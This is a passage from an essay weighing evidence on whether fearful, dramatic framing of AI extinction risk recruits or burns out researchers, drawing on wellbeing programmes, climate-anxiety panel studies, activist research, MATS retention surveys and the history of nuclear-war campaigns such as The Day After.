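Even if the stakes turned out to be the cause, that wouldn't show whether dramatic framing contributes. Two people can both think AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, while one pictures it every night and the other thinks mostly about chip regulations. A survey would have to measure both how large people believe the danger is and how they think about it.

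### Support programmes

Several organisations are trying to help before the cause is known. Rethink Wellbeing runs online groups for effective altruists based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. More than 350 people applied in 2023. In an early study of 42 participants, mental health improved over 12 weeks and participants reported about nine more productive hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* describes similar gains in productivity and mental health from the 2024 programme.

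Nine hours a week would be a very large gain from a short course, but the study of 42 people only compared them before and after. People often sign up for help when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. If someone's productive hours vary between 25 and 35 a week and they join during a 25-hour week, a return to their average would look like a gain of five hours even if the course did nothing. Participants also judged their own productivity after spending weeks trying to raise it, which may have biased their answers.

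About half of the nine hours came from working longer. That may be good for someone whose depression had kept them from working, but 68% of Greenberg's respondents already found it hard to stop working.

The registered trial *Global controlled trial on effects of an online self help program* compares versions of the course, including an original version with a weekly two-hour group session. It should show whether a cheaper version works as well. To show whether the course works at all, Rethink Wellbeing would need to compare people taking it with people still waiting to start.

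Therapists may also have to adapt CBT to people who fear extinction. A standard exercise asks anxious people to weigh the evidence for their worry, which often reassures someone who thinks a friend has stopped liking them. Greenberg thinks the exercise is useless for someone who has studied AI risk for years and still finds it alarming. Such a person can, however, change how often they think about the risk and what they do when they feel afraid.

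Some people want to reach newcomers before they need treatment. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?*, written by someone who often talks to people grappling with existential risk for the first time, proposes proactive therapy among other measures. The writer guesses that all the measures together might cost about $300,000. That would be cheap if it kept even a few good researchers working, but there is no evidence yet that it would.

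### Choosing not to go mad

Some people say they cope without a programme. Yudkowsky tells journalists that he dislikes drama and that the end of the world isn't about him, and he explains what he means in his December 2025 post about staying sane. He has three methods, which he expected to help almost nobody else.

One way Yudkowsky copes is by refusing to follow the trope, common in fiction, of characters going mad as the world ends. He writes fiction himself and finds the trope obvious and dull. He thinks an intelligent character wouldn't make their own distress worse for the sake of a better scene, so he won't either. He traces the habit to about the age of nine, when he decided not to turn into Raistlin Majere, a brilliant and bitter wizard from a series of fantasy novels. He thinks many journalists who ask how he is coping want to write about a tortured soul, and he refuses to act like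 one.

Yudkowsky also keeps himself out of the centre of the story. Long ago he met someone who expected to build artificial general intelligence and who, after talking to him, began agonising about having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this person had never been close to succeeding, but it was their finding "a new way of being the story's subject" that made him roll his eyes. He sides with President Truman against Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later told Truman of his remorse. Yudkowsky spent his teenage years trying to speed up self-improving AI. He worked out what he had got wrong and changed his approach, but saw no reason to make a show of regret.

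His last method is simply to decide to stay sane, which he knows sounds unhelpful. He describes a part of his mind that seems to predict his next actions but actually plans them. If he can't get out of bed, he can picture himself getting up in a few seconds and let the picture turn into movement. Similarly, he avoids keeping a mental picture of himself falling apart when the news gets worse. He insists that this isn't lying to himself, because he keeps it separate from his actual forecasts. He also warns that people who keep telling themselves a breakdown would be natural may have one for that reason.

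Yudkowsky calls staying sane as the world ends a "skill issue", meaning that people may be able to learn it, not that they should feel bad for failing. He makes an exception for people whose problem is brain chemistry, and thinks medication would help them more, if it works for them.

Raymond Arnold found it helpful to hear that melodrama is a choice, and he describes turning his own down from time to time. This suggests that some people can reduce the drama without giving up the work. Other readers were less sure that such advice works for everyone. One had asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and two weeks later she thanked him for helping to cure her. He expected the same question to be profoundly unhelpful to more than 95% of people in her position.

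Kaj Sotala raised the most serious objection, arguing that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. The end of the world is so unlike anything people have prepared for that they may not know what a sane response would be. For example, someone who has lived to leave a mark on the world won't know how to live if there will soon be nothing to leave a mark on. Yudkowsky answered with a "base plan" of "Stay still, die quietly." He wrote that this is already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it.

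This is a good rule for avoiding harm, but it doesn't help anyone choose useful work. Another commenter similarly argued that sanity requires much more than not flailing around. A sane person also has to take in new information, the commenter said, and contempt for journalists might lead Yudkowsky to waste a real chance to influence public debate. The commenter asked what his overall plan was.

Drama didn't seem to be the problem for one anxious reader, who used to study *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, before bed and couldn't sleep. The reader's girlfriend suggested that the book might be the cause, and the problem went away once the reader stopped. The reader said they had not switched to reading it during the day.

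*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* recommends nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's approach. Its author, a new parent, compares expecting doom to having a terminally ill loved one, except that everyone has the disease. The author had hoped that people would live for thousands of years, and cries at the thought of losing that future. The guide advises people to make room for these feelings, because fighting them makes things worse and pleasure can coexist with grief. It also advises against distraction. The author would rather look at the doom too much than too little, even if that hurts.

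Both writers want to keep feelings from distorting beliefs, and the guide is more specific about how this can happen. Its author is tempted to become certain of doom, because bad news hurts less when there is no hope to lose, and warns that depression makes every prediction gloomier. The author estimates the chance of survival at perhaps 3% or 5% and keeps working in case humanity gets lucky.

One writer keeps going by refusing to dwell on the tragedy, and another by grieving over it. Neither account shows that a particular amount of drama is necessary, and people may do best with whatever suits their temperament. But both writers gave their advice after they had already found a way to live with the danger.

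### The people who leave

Dramatic framing may lead some people to disengage. tcelferact, an EA Forum user, wrote that titles like "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" were "extremely tough emotionally" and made them use the forum less. They wanted authors to consider what they were asking readers to do, but didn't ask them to soften their forecasts. They approved of Yudkowsky's letter to *Time* magazine because, though harrowing, it called for particular policies.

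Some people replied that truth should come before readers' feelings, and tcelferact largely agreed. Truth and readers' feelings conflict less often than these replies suggest, since an author can change a title without changing the forecast. Another reader proposed labels that would let people hide pessimistic posts, but tcelferact worried that hiding only the bad news would mislead them.

Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, thought the forum needed more anger. He argued that despair makes people passive, whereas moral outrage leads them to rally others against a common threat. He acknowledged that outrage can also feed tribalism, cloud judgement and motivate violence. The attack on Altman's home gives the concern about violence more weight, though nobody knows how much rhetoric contributed to it.

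A survey can easily miss a reader like tcelferact. Clearer Thinking invited people who had left the work, but it posted the invitation on the same forum, where those who had stopped reading because of the gloom were unlikely to see it. Suppose 100 people enter the field, 40 burn out, and 20 of those 40 leave. A survey of the 80 who remain would find 20 with burnout, or 25%, even though 40% of those who entered had burned out.

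This survivor bias makes the field look healthier than it is, while self-selection by people who are struggling makes it look worse. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so there is no reason to think they cancel out. Survivor bias could also explain why Greenberg found so few clinical disorders, since people with severe depression may have already left the field or lacked the energy to respond.

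The personal accounts have the same problem. If fear leads nine people to quit and motivates a tenth, the tenth may write an essay about how fear keeps people going. A more reliable survey would start from a complete list, such as everyone who began an AI safety fellowship in a given year, and try especially hard to reach those who had left.

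## Studies that follow people over years

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether fear came before or after the work and how many people dropped out. The panel studies closest to this subject are about climate change. Their participants mostly save energy, volunteer or protest, which is very different from doing research for a living, and the studies that test whether emotion leads to action last a year at most.

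### Climate emotion and later action

*Reciprocal relations between climate change anxiety and pro-environmental behavior* reports on 1,355 people in Germany who answered two surveys six months apart. Those who were more anxious about the climate in the first survey behaved in a slightly greener way by the second than their earlier behaviour would predict. People who did more at the start also became slightly more anxious. Both links were weak, but they remained after the researchers adjusted for people's values, which might otherwise explain why the same people worry and act.

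Surveys at two dates can't easily separate a change in one person from a lasting difference between two people. Suppose Anna is always more anxious than Ben and always does more. Anxiety will then correlate with action, even if a frightening month has never changed what Anna does. Adjusting for earlier behaviour only partly solves this, because a single survey measures only roughly how active someone usually is. Dramatic framing is supposed to raise people's feelings above their usual level, so a better test is whether Anna does more than usual after an unusually anxious month.

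McLean (2024), in *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?*, ran that test on 700 Australian and New Zealand adults, using five monthly surveys and a model that used only departures from each person's own average. Being more anxious than usual did not predict more action the following month (estimated effect 0.004, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.07). Acting greener than usual didn't predict less anxiety either, although that estimate was much less precise (0.188, from −0.26 to 0.64). Yet across the whole sample, people who were more anxious on average did act more, with a correlation of 0.35, as in the example of Anna and Ben.

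Most of these people were barely anxious, and neither their anxiety nor their behaviour changed much from month to month, so the study could have missed a real effect. In an exploratory analysis of people's averages, action rose steeply with anxiety up to a score of 1.43, on a scale that starts at 1, and then hardly rose any further, so very anxious people did about as much as slightly anxious people.

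McLean contrasts these results with a French study by Pavani and colleagues (2023), in which 167 adults answered two surveys a month apart. Each extra point of anxiety predicted about 0.15 points more green behaviour, mainly among people who had been doing little. But that study has the same problem as the German one, because it used only two surveys.

In *When eco-anger (but not eco-anxiety nor eco-sadness) makes you change!*, Contreras, Blanchard and colleagues asked 102 Belgian adults to rate their feelings and behaviour every evening for 60 days. When people were angrier than usual about the climate, they were more likely to behave in an environmentally friendly way the next day, but anxiety and sadness had no such effect. This gives some support to Geoffrey Miller's view that the EA Forum needed more anger. However, green behaviour unexpectedly also predicted more anger the next day,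 and the researchers worry about what happens to people who commit themselves to a cause where change is slow. Participants rated their own behaviour with a single slider, and the study measured effects over one day, which is very short compared with a career.

The British study *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 people aged 16 to 35 three times, six months apart. Of these, 151 called themselves environmental activists or volunteers, and the other 90 came from the general population. The researchers tested whether being an activist or volunteer predicted later feelings, but not whether feelings predicted who stayed active.

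In the first six months, the activists' and volunteers' climate distress rose by 5.4 points relative to the general population. They also gained in wellbeing, hope and connection with other people, and had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. Over the next six months, their climate distress fell by about the same amount relative to the general population, and they seem to have lost some of the added hope. A researcher who stopped at six months would have missed this fall and concluded that activism makes people more upset about the climate.

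These people were already active when the study began, so it is odd that their wellbeing rose so much in six months, by 5.6 points relative to the others on a scale from 7 to 35. Only 127 people answered the last survey. The researchers gave extra weight to respondents who resembled those who dropped out of the survey in age, income and other characteristics, but if burned-out activists quit both the movement and the survey, the results will still look too good.

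| Study | People and timing | Does emotion predict later action? | Does action predict later emotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras and colleagues | 102, daily for 60 days | Anger does; anxiety and sadness don't | Yes, more anger |
| Pavani and colleagues | 167, one month apart | Anxiety does, modestly | Not covered here |
| McLean | 700, monthly for five surveys | No effect of anxiety detected | No effect on anxiety detected |
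| *Reciprocal relations* | 1,355, six months apart | Anxiety does, weakly | Yes, slightly more anxiety |
| Thompson and colleagues | 241, at 0, 6 and 12 months | Not tested | More distress at six months, then less |

So the studies that find anxiety leading to action are the ones least able to rule out lasting differences between people as the explanation. The two that track changes within a person find no such effect. In *Feeling anxious and being engaged in a warming world*, Becht, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) looked for the opposite effect, paralysis among very anxious adolescents, and found little sign of it in three studies with 2,211 participants. The strength of the link between anxiety and activism depended on whether the adolescents believed that effort could still prevent the worst, but the link between anxiety and private habits like recycling did not. The activism result is more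 relevant here because AI safety work is more like activism than like recycling.

### Worry and impairment

The anxiety scale that McLean used measures effects more severe than worry, such as difficulty concentrating or finishing work because of thoughts about climate change. Someone can worry about a danger every day and still sleep well, so low scores don't mean that people are unconcerned.

Thompson and colleagues measured distress separately from impairment, which they defined as effects on things like work, sleep and relationships. The activists and volunteers started with more impairment than the general population. Over the year, their impairment fell by 5.5 points relative to the general population's, while the change in their distress was small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps they learned to live with the distress, which is roughly what Soares hopes his readers will do.

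The longest of these studies, *Climate change-related worry among Australian adolescents* (Sciberras and Fernando, 2022), uses data on young people's climate worry from age 10–11 to age 18–19, when 3,037 of them took part. About 13% had been very worried throughout. At 18–19 they followed news and politics more than those with moderate worry, but also had more symptoms of depression. Another 24% had become more worried as they grew up. They too followed the news more than the moderate group, but were no more depressed.

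This suggests that growing concern need not come with depression, but it can't show that worry made anyone more engaged, because the surveys measured engagement and depression only at the end. Teenagers who follow the news also hear more about climate change, which could explain why they worry more. Reading about politics is also a much weaker outcome than taking action.

Other studies suggest that concern by itself does little harm. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* reports little evidence from a long-running British study that climate concern affected the later mental health of people aged about 30. Williams (2024), in *Climate anxiety and its association with health behaviours*, followed people over time and concluded that making them anxious about the climate may not always have a significant effect on their health and well-being. In a one-time Spanish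 survey, *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?*, worry helped explain why people who took climate change seriously were more willing to act, but anxiety did not. Even the committed activists had low anxiety scores.

For someone writing about AI risk, the distinction matters more than the total amount of emotion. A sober article can convince a reader that extinction is a real possibility and leave them with ordinary worry for years. If a more vivid version keeps the same reader awake at night, these studies give no evidence that the lost sleep will lead to more work.

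### From shock to staying

The sociologist James Jasper uses the term "moral shock" for an event or piece of information so outrageous that it moves a person to act, even if they don't know anyone in the movement. In a 1995 paper, Jasper and Jane Poulsen found that such shocks were especially important for animal rights activists, who had often joined after seeing disturbing images. Opponents of a nuclear power plant had more often joined through friends and earlier campaigns. Shock can therefore bring in people with no ties to a movement, which is valuable for a small field.

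For *The Persistent Activist*, Downton and Wehr (1997) interviewed thirty peace activists in Colorado to explain why some people stay in the movement after a threat has faded and most protesters have left. Those who persisted had typically formed close ties to a peace group, come to see activism as part of who they were, and arranged their jobs and family lives to make room for it. They had also found ways to deal with burnout. They felt a sense of urgency, but they also had a vision of what they wanted and believed their work had some effect.

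Interviews with people who stayed can't show that friends in the movement and a vision of peace kept them involved, because those who left may have had both. Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer includes a comparison group. In 1964 civil rights organisations recruited mostly white northern students to spend a dangerous summer in Mississippi registering black voters. McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 239 who were accepted but withdrew. Both groups had written about the cause with conviction, but those who went belonged to more political organisations and knew more of the other volunteers. When McAdam surveyed members of both groups about 20 years later, those who had gone were still more politically active, though the summer itself may have changed them.

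*Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action* (Castiglione, Brick and colleagues, 2022) points in the same direction. It tested a 12-week series of videos meant to turn people into activists. The videos increased people's emotional engagement and their confidence that they could make a difference, alone and together, a combination that does well in experiments on health messages. But they didn't increase attendance at activism events, which the researchers observed directly instead of relying on self-reports. In interviews, participants said they were tired of video calls and had wanted more social contact than the programme gave them.

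The Plowshares movement is an extreme case of persistence. Its members, many of them radical Catholics, break into military sites, hammer on weapons and wait for the police. Some have spent years in prison. In *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement*, Nepstad used 54 surveys, 35 interviews and observation to study how they keep this up. She attributes much of the American movement's survival to communities in which members live, pray and hold rituals together. These communities help look after children and pay bills while a parent is in prison.

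Close communities also work as what sociologists call plausibility structures, groups that keep a belief credible because everyone in them shares it. Most Americans think hitting a missile with a hammer is pointless, but it seems much more sensible to someone having dinner with six people who have done it. Expecting AI to kill everyone can similarly seem unreasonable among friends who have never thought about it, which may be one reason the Solstice and the forums matter to people in the field. But a community can sustain a false belief just as well as a true one. If AI turned out to be much safer than people in the field feared, strong friendships would make it harder for them to notice and leave.

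The Plowshares activists suggest that some people can keep working without believing they will succeed. The American branch stresses moral witness, and one admirer of Nepstad's book describes religious pacifists' determination "to act without concern for the consequences". Their reward is having done right, whether or not any government disarms. Yudkowsky's "dignity" offers something similar to people without a religion, although he still counts small improvements in the odds.

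Other branches put more weight on results. Nepstad and a co-author studied the movement's international spread and found that the Swedish and British groups both changed its symbols, strategy and organisation. Part of the British movement made measurable progress towards disarmament, but the Swedish movement couldn't keep going, so aiming for results doesn't guarantee that people will last. The American example doesn't show that witness alone is enough either, because it also included free childcare.

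### Why activists leave

Bert Klandermans, a Dutch social psychologist whose research included the peace movement, describes leaving a movement as a gradual process. People first stop getting enough out of taking part, perhaps because meetings are dull or the campaign is losing. Their commitment weakens, and they begin to think about quitting. Then some event, often a small one such as a quarrel or a new job, prompts them to leave. Someone who gives the quarrel as the reason may have been losing commitment for a year.

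Klandermans also distinguishes three kinds of commitment. People may stay because they love the group, feel morally obliged to stay, or have invested so much that they would lose a lot by leaving. Plowshares communities strengthen all three. A frightening message about AI mainly strengthens the sense of obligation, and it can do so even if the recruit has no colleagues to become attached to.

For a 2019 paper, Paul Gorski, an American education scholar, and two colleagues interviewed 17 animal rights activists who had burned out. Some described the strain of constantly thinking about animals' suffering, which is the closest parallel to living with the thought of extinction. But they also blamed infighting, poor treatment by other activists, and a movement culture that discouraged them from looking after themselves. In a separate study of 30 racial justice activists, Gorski again found that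 conflict inside the movement contributed to burnout.

These studies included only activists who had burned out, so they have the opposite selection problem from interviews with people who stayed. Activists who never burned out may have put up with just as much infighting. Still, the accounts are a reason not to blame burnout entirely on the cause people work for. A bad manager, for example, may be why a researcher leaves AI safety after two years, even if the conversation at lunch was also gloomy.

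The studies of activists suggest that shock or fear can bring people to a first meeting, but that friends, a role that fits around the rest of life, and some reason to think the effort worthwhile often matter more in keeping them involved. One young activist in the British study told Thompson and colleagues that dread, anxiety and anger start to fade as people get more involved, and that a kind of "community levity" replaces them. Another said that anger still drove them: "when I'm angry I will fight back". One person who wasn't involved recalled wanting to do more for the environment when there still seemed to be hope, before too much bad news brought on a feeling of doom.

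The evidence for this pattern is more limited than the number of books on protest suggests. Most of it comes from asking people why they joined or left, and people tend to remember motives that fit what they did next. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of the psychological research, criticizes studies for not properly separating long-term involvement from turning up once. Gawerc (2015), in *Persistent Peacebuilders*, similarly found very little research on how people persevere for years when the work is dangerous. Most activists, unlike researchers, also aren't paid, and a salary probably keeps some people in AI safety who would have left the peace movement even with a strong community.

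### What is known about AI safety

No study appears to have shown people who work on existential risk different framings of the danger and then followed them for years. No panel study seems to have measured how they felt about the risk and later checked who was still working on it. The little research that exists follows careers or forum posts, but doesn't measure how framing affects either.

The usual figure is that about 80% of people who complete the MATS research fellowship are still in AI safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), MATS's own report by utilistrutil, gives 78%, based on a survey in early to mid-2024 of people who took part in the first four programmes, between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Those 78% said they were working or interning on alignment or on methods of controlling AI, or doing alignment research independently.

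Just 72 people, or 46% of the alumni, answered the survey, which implies about 157 alumni. About 56 reported doing such work. The true share is presumably between 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were still in the field, and 90%, if all of them were. However, people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey from it. Some alumni had also finished the programme less than a year earlier, so the figure is weak evidence of who will stay in the field for a decade.

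People counted as "still in the field" may also be in temporary positions. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that, within five months of a later programme, 61% of scholars were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. But 33% were pursuing independent research, which often depends on a grant that runs out within a year. Someone may therefore count as retained in one survey and be looking for work by the next, without having become less worried about AI. Staying isn't always good for safety either. Three MATS alumni told the organisation that they were working or interning on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful, and someone could do that for years while very worried about the risk.

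Forum posts show that how people talk about the danger can change. One group of researchers analysed 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They distinguished abstract risks, such as a superintelligence that turns all matter into paperclips, from tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk and used a computer to measure which set each post resembled more.

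After ChatGPT came out, the posts shifted clearly towards tangible risks, and a little further after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the forum didn't split into camps. This suggests that a community founded on dramatic scenarios can move towards more practical concerns without replacing its members. The shift fits less well with Valentine's fear that the community is transfixed by horror, although posts about tangible risks such as malware can be as gloomy as posts about a paperclip-making AI.

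Some of the shift may only be a change in vocabulary. One of the example sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT, which nobody could have written about before it existed. The analysis also misses anyone who stopped posting, whether they found the forum too bleak or got a job working on AI risk.

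## The nuclear precedent

Americans' fear of nuclear war surged three times during the Cold War: after Hiroshima, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and in the early 1980s. Each time, campaigners tried to turn the fear into support for a treaty.

### Scaring people into rationality

In June 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, a group of Chicago scientists who had worked on the bomb warned the US government against using it. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of their report, according to the Nuclear Museum. He then became founding editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the bomb project set up to warn the public.

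These scientists wanted an international body to control atomic energy, and many thought that only frightened voters would demand one. The historian Paul Boyer documents in *Fallout* (1998) how openly they discussed this. The office manager of one group advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, began a magazine article with "I write this to frighten you." In 1947 *Reader's Digest* described a hypothetical atomic explosion that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing within six weeks. The campaign's best-known book, *One World or None* (1946), had contributions from Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer. In it the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, imagined the same destruction in Manhattan.

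Some people objected at the time. Bohr himself wanted more emphasis on what nations could achieve by cooperating. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, called fear "an unreliable ally", though he also had political reasons to stress the benefits of atomic energy.

The fear affected politics, but not as the scientists had hoped. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. When President Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him. A year later Rabinowitch wrote that scientists had tried to frighten people into rationality but had instead "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". He thought the public was "half-educated" because it had learned that the bomb was terrible but not that negotiation offered the best protection.

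Witte's model of fear appeals doesn't quite cover this failure. Americans who wanted a hydrogen bomb were trying to control the danger rather than avoid their fear, but they trusted the bomb more than the remedy the scientists recommended. Health experiments rarely have this problem because nobody promotes a rival to the vaccine recommended in a tetanus leaflet. A reader who learns that superhuman AI could decide the fate of the world may want a treaty, or may want their own country to build it first.

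Boyer goes further and argues that the arms race was rooted in the terror the scientists had cultivated. That is hard to establish. People were already afraid after Hiroshima, and Boyer acknowledges that Soviet policy and anti-communist hysteria also weakened the scientists' influence. Americans might still have wanted a bigger bomb than the Soviet Union's without warnings from scientists like Urey.

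### What the warnings got wrong

The title *One World or None* presented a choice between a united world and destruction, and so far neither has happened. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. The race continued, and nobody has since set off a nuclear weapon except in a test.

Fear of nuclear war also led the philosopher Bertrand Russell to argue in the late 1940s that, while only the United States had the bomb, it should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. If American leaders had followed his advice and the Soviets had refused, he might have helped cause a war while trying to prevent a worse one.

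But the danger could have been real even though no nuclear war has happened. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 44%. At 10% a year, it would have been about one in 5,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that war was nearly certain, but only weak evidence against the view that the risk was serious.

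### The scientists who stayed

By 1947 many of the activist scientists were exhausted from speaking and writing, and demoralised because international control was failing. Boyer writes that they began to drift away from politics. Rabinowitch stayed, and combined research on photosynthesis with editing the Bulletin until his death in 1973.

The magazine's most famous image, the Doomsday Clock, first appeared on its cover in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight, largely because that looked good. After the Soviet test in 1949, Rabinowitch moved it to three minutes, and the Clock became a running judgement of how close humanity was to destroying itself. It didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which was over before the editors could respond. By July 2026 it stood at 85 seconds to midnight, and the magazine was running essays on whether doomsday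 films had inspired any activism (introduced in Drollette, 2026). The Clock is good at getting attention, but no one has measured how many people it has led to work on the problem.

The Pugwash conferences are another lasting institution that grew out of a dramatic text. In a 1955 manifesto, Russell, Einstein and nine others asked whether people would put an end to the human race or renounce war. Two years later 22 participants from both sides of the Cold War, including Rabinowitch, met in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Later meetings were mostly private, and much of the discussion was technical. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the bomb project in 1944, organised them for many years and was still campaigning in his nineties. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

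These scientists often said that they felt responsible. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago group didn't claim to be politicians but believed that, as citizens, they had to tell the world what they knew. The Wilson Quarterly similarly describes the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, formed in 1946, as "not just alarmist". Costa also finds a sense of responsibility among Italian physicists. Their country had no bomb, but their colleagues' research had helped make one possible.

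A feeling of responsibility may last longer than fear because it doesn't depend on the latest news. Signing a treaty doesn't change the fact that a physicist helped build the bomb. But the scientists who gave up in 1947 had presumably felt responsible too. Those who stayed also had other jobs that supported them, work to do, such as publishing a magazine or preparing a conference, and colleagues who expected them to turn up, much like the peace activists who persisted.

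An institution can also outlast the people who work there. Pope (2026), in *The Bulletin to be awarded the Miwon Peace Prize*, reports that the Bulletin won the prize for 80 years of work. The magazine could have lasted that long even if every editor had burned out after five years, as long as someone was always willing to take over.

### Fallout and the test ban

Fear worked better in the campaign against nuclear testing. After an American test series in 1954, scientists warned that radioactive material, including strontium-90, was drifting around the world and getting into pastures and milk. Officials played down the danger, but newspapers publicised it and activist groups organised the alarmed public. Boyer thinks this fear played a crucial role in the pressure that led to the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground.

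Campaigners against fallout could tell parents that the danger was in their children's milk. They were also asking for an end to atmospheric tests, which governments could agree to fairly easily because each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. International control of atomic energy would have required the Soviet Union to let inspectors in. Public fear was not the only cause of the test ban, since the missile crisis had frightened the leaders on both sides a few months before it.

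The treaty moved tests underground but didn't limit the number of weapons. Even so, the movement shrank. According to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, some activists were exhausted after a decade of struggle, many thought the treaty and better relations with the Soviet Union had ended the crisis, and others left to oppose the Vietnam War. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* quotes a 1984 article in which Boyer asks whether the complacency was justified. It probably wasn't, since the world's stockpile grew from over 30,000 warheads in 1963 to over 50,000 in 1980.

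David Meyer, who studies protest movements, notes that an issue's visibility doesn't necessarily reflect its urgency. He credits committed activists with occasionally making nuclear weapons visible and winning modest reforms through extraordinary effort. The test ban fits this description. It also suggests that campaigns that rely on fear may lose supporters if a partial victory makes them feel safe while most of the danger remains.

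### Psychic numbing and the freeze

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered another explanation for public apathy. In 1962 he interviewed 75 survivors of Hiroshima. Many said that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they could still see what was happening around them. Lifton came to call this psychic numbing. He later argued that people who had never been near a bomb did something similar, knowing that nuclear war could kill them but keeping that knowledge apart from their feelings. He wanted people to imagine what the weapons would do.

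If Lifton was right, a vivid warning might break through people's numbness. But the survivors had gone numb because they had seen too much, so a film full of burned bodies could also make viewers more numb. It is hard to tell whether someone is numb, thinks nuclear war is unlikely, or has decided that they can't prevent it. American adults' beliefs about nuclear war changed little in the four decades after Hiroshima, even though the weapons changed enormously, and this could reflect either numbness or a settled opinion.

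The campaign for a nuclear freeze, which called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, used fear. Helen Caldicott, a doctor, became famous for lectures describing what a bomb would do to the audience's city. But Randall Forsberg, who wrote the campaign's founding proposal in 1980, had become interested in disarmament through a puzzle. While working as a typist, she learned that talks on a complete test ban had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three, and she wondered why they hadn't compromised on five.

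In June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York for disarmament, and that November voters in eight of nine states approved a nuclear freeze, though the superpowers never agreed to one. The following March President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield that would destroy incoming missiles. Boyer thinks the proposal undercut the movement. Like the hydrogen bomb in 1950, the shield offered frightened people a remedy that didn't require them to trust the Soviet Union.

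### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, with 62% of the television sets in use tuned to the film.

The public's fear predated the film. Powell reports in a master's thesis that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already declining. Wellerstein (2026), in *Thirteen films that are essential to understanding the nuclear age*, argues that nuclear films draw on existing anxieties and also help shape how people discuss them. When a frightening film coincides with a large movement, the same fear may therefore have produced both.

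In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed people two weeks before the film aired and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

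Many of these changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the controversy surrounding the film contributed to its impact, which is plausible because newspapers and schools had discussed the film for weeks. But without a group that missed both the film and the controversy, nobody can separate the controversy's effect from that of other news, such as the Soviet Union walking out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

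For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran nationwide telephone surveys on the night of the broadcast, before and after the film. They found that it had not transformed people's views on armaments or nuclear war. They also checked communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups for signs of action, and found that the film had not mobilised a new movement. The one surprise was that people rallied behind Reagan.

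These results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. A viewer can feel hopeless and intend to act without changing their mind about missiles. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, make a similar distinction between standard surveys, which they think capture abstract opinions, and surveys with simulated crises, which bring out emotional attitudes. For anyone hoping to recruit people, though, viewers' later actions matter more than either result. The film reached tens of millions of people and increased their intention to act, but there was no surge of new campaigners.

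One study compared students who had seen the film with 316 who hadn't. Viewers generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. This might mean the film counteracted an effect of the publicity, but the students weren't randomly assigned to watch it, and most other studies found nothing similar. One man in a smaller study of viewers' moods wrote "drained" on his questionnaire and dropped out.

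### One viewer at Camp David

Reagan watched the film at Camp David more than a month before the broadcast. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in his rhetoric and policy. If so, the film may have achieved more by frightening Reagan than by frightening the 100 million people who saw the broadcast.

Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October says the film was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". People who believe the film changed history often quote this line. But the entry goes on to give Reagan's own reaction, which was that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and ensure there was never a nuclear war. This was already his policy. In April 1982 he had said publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

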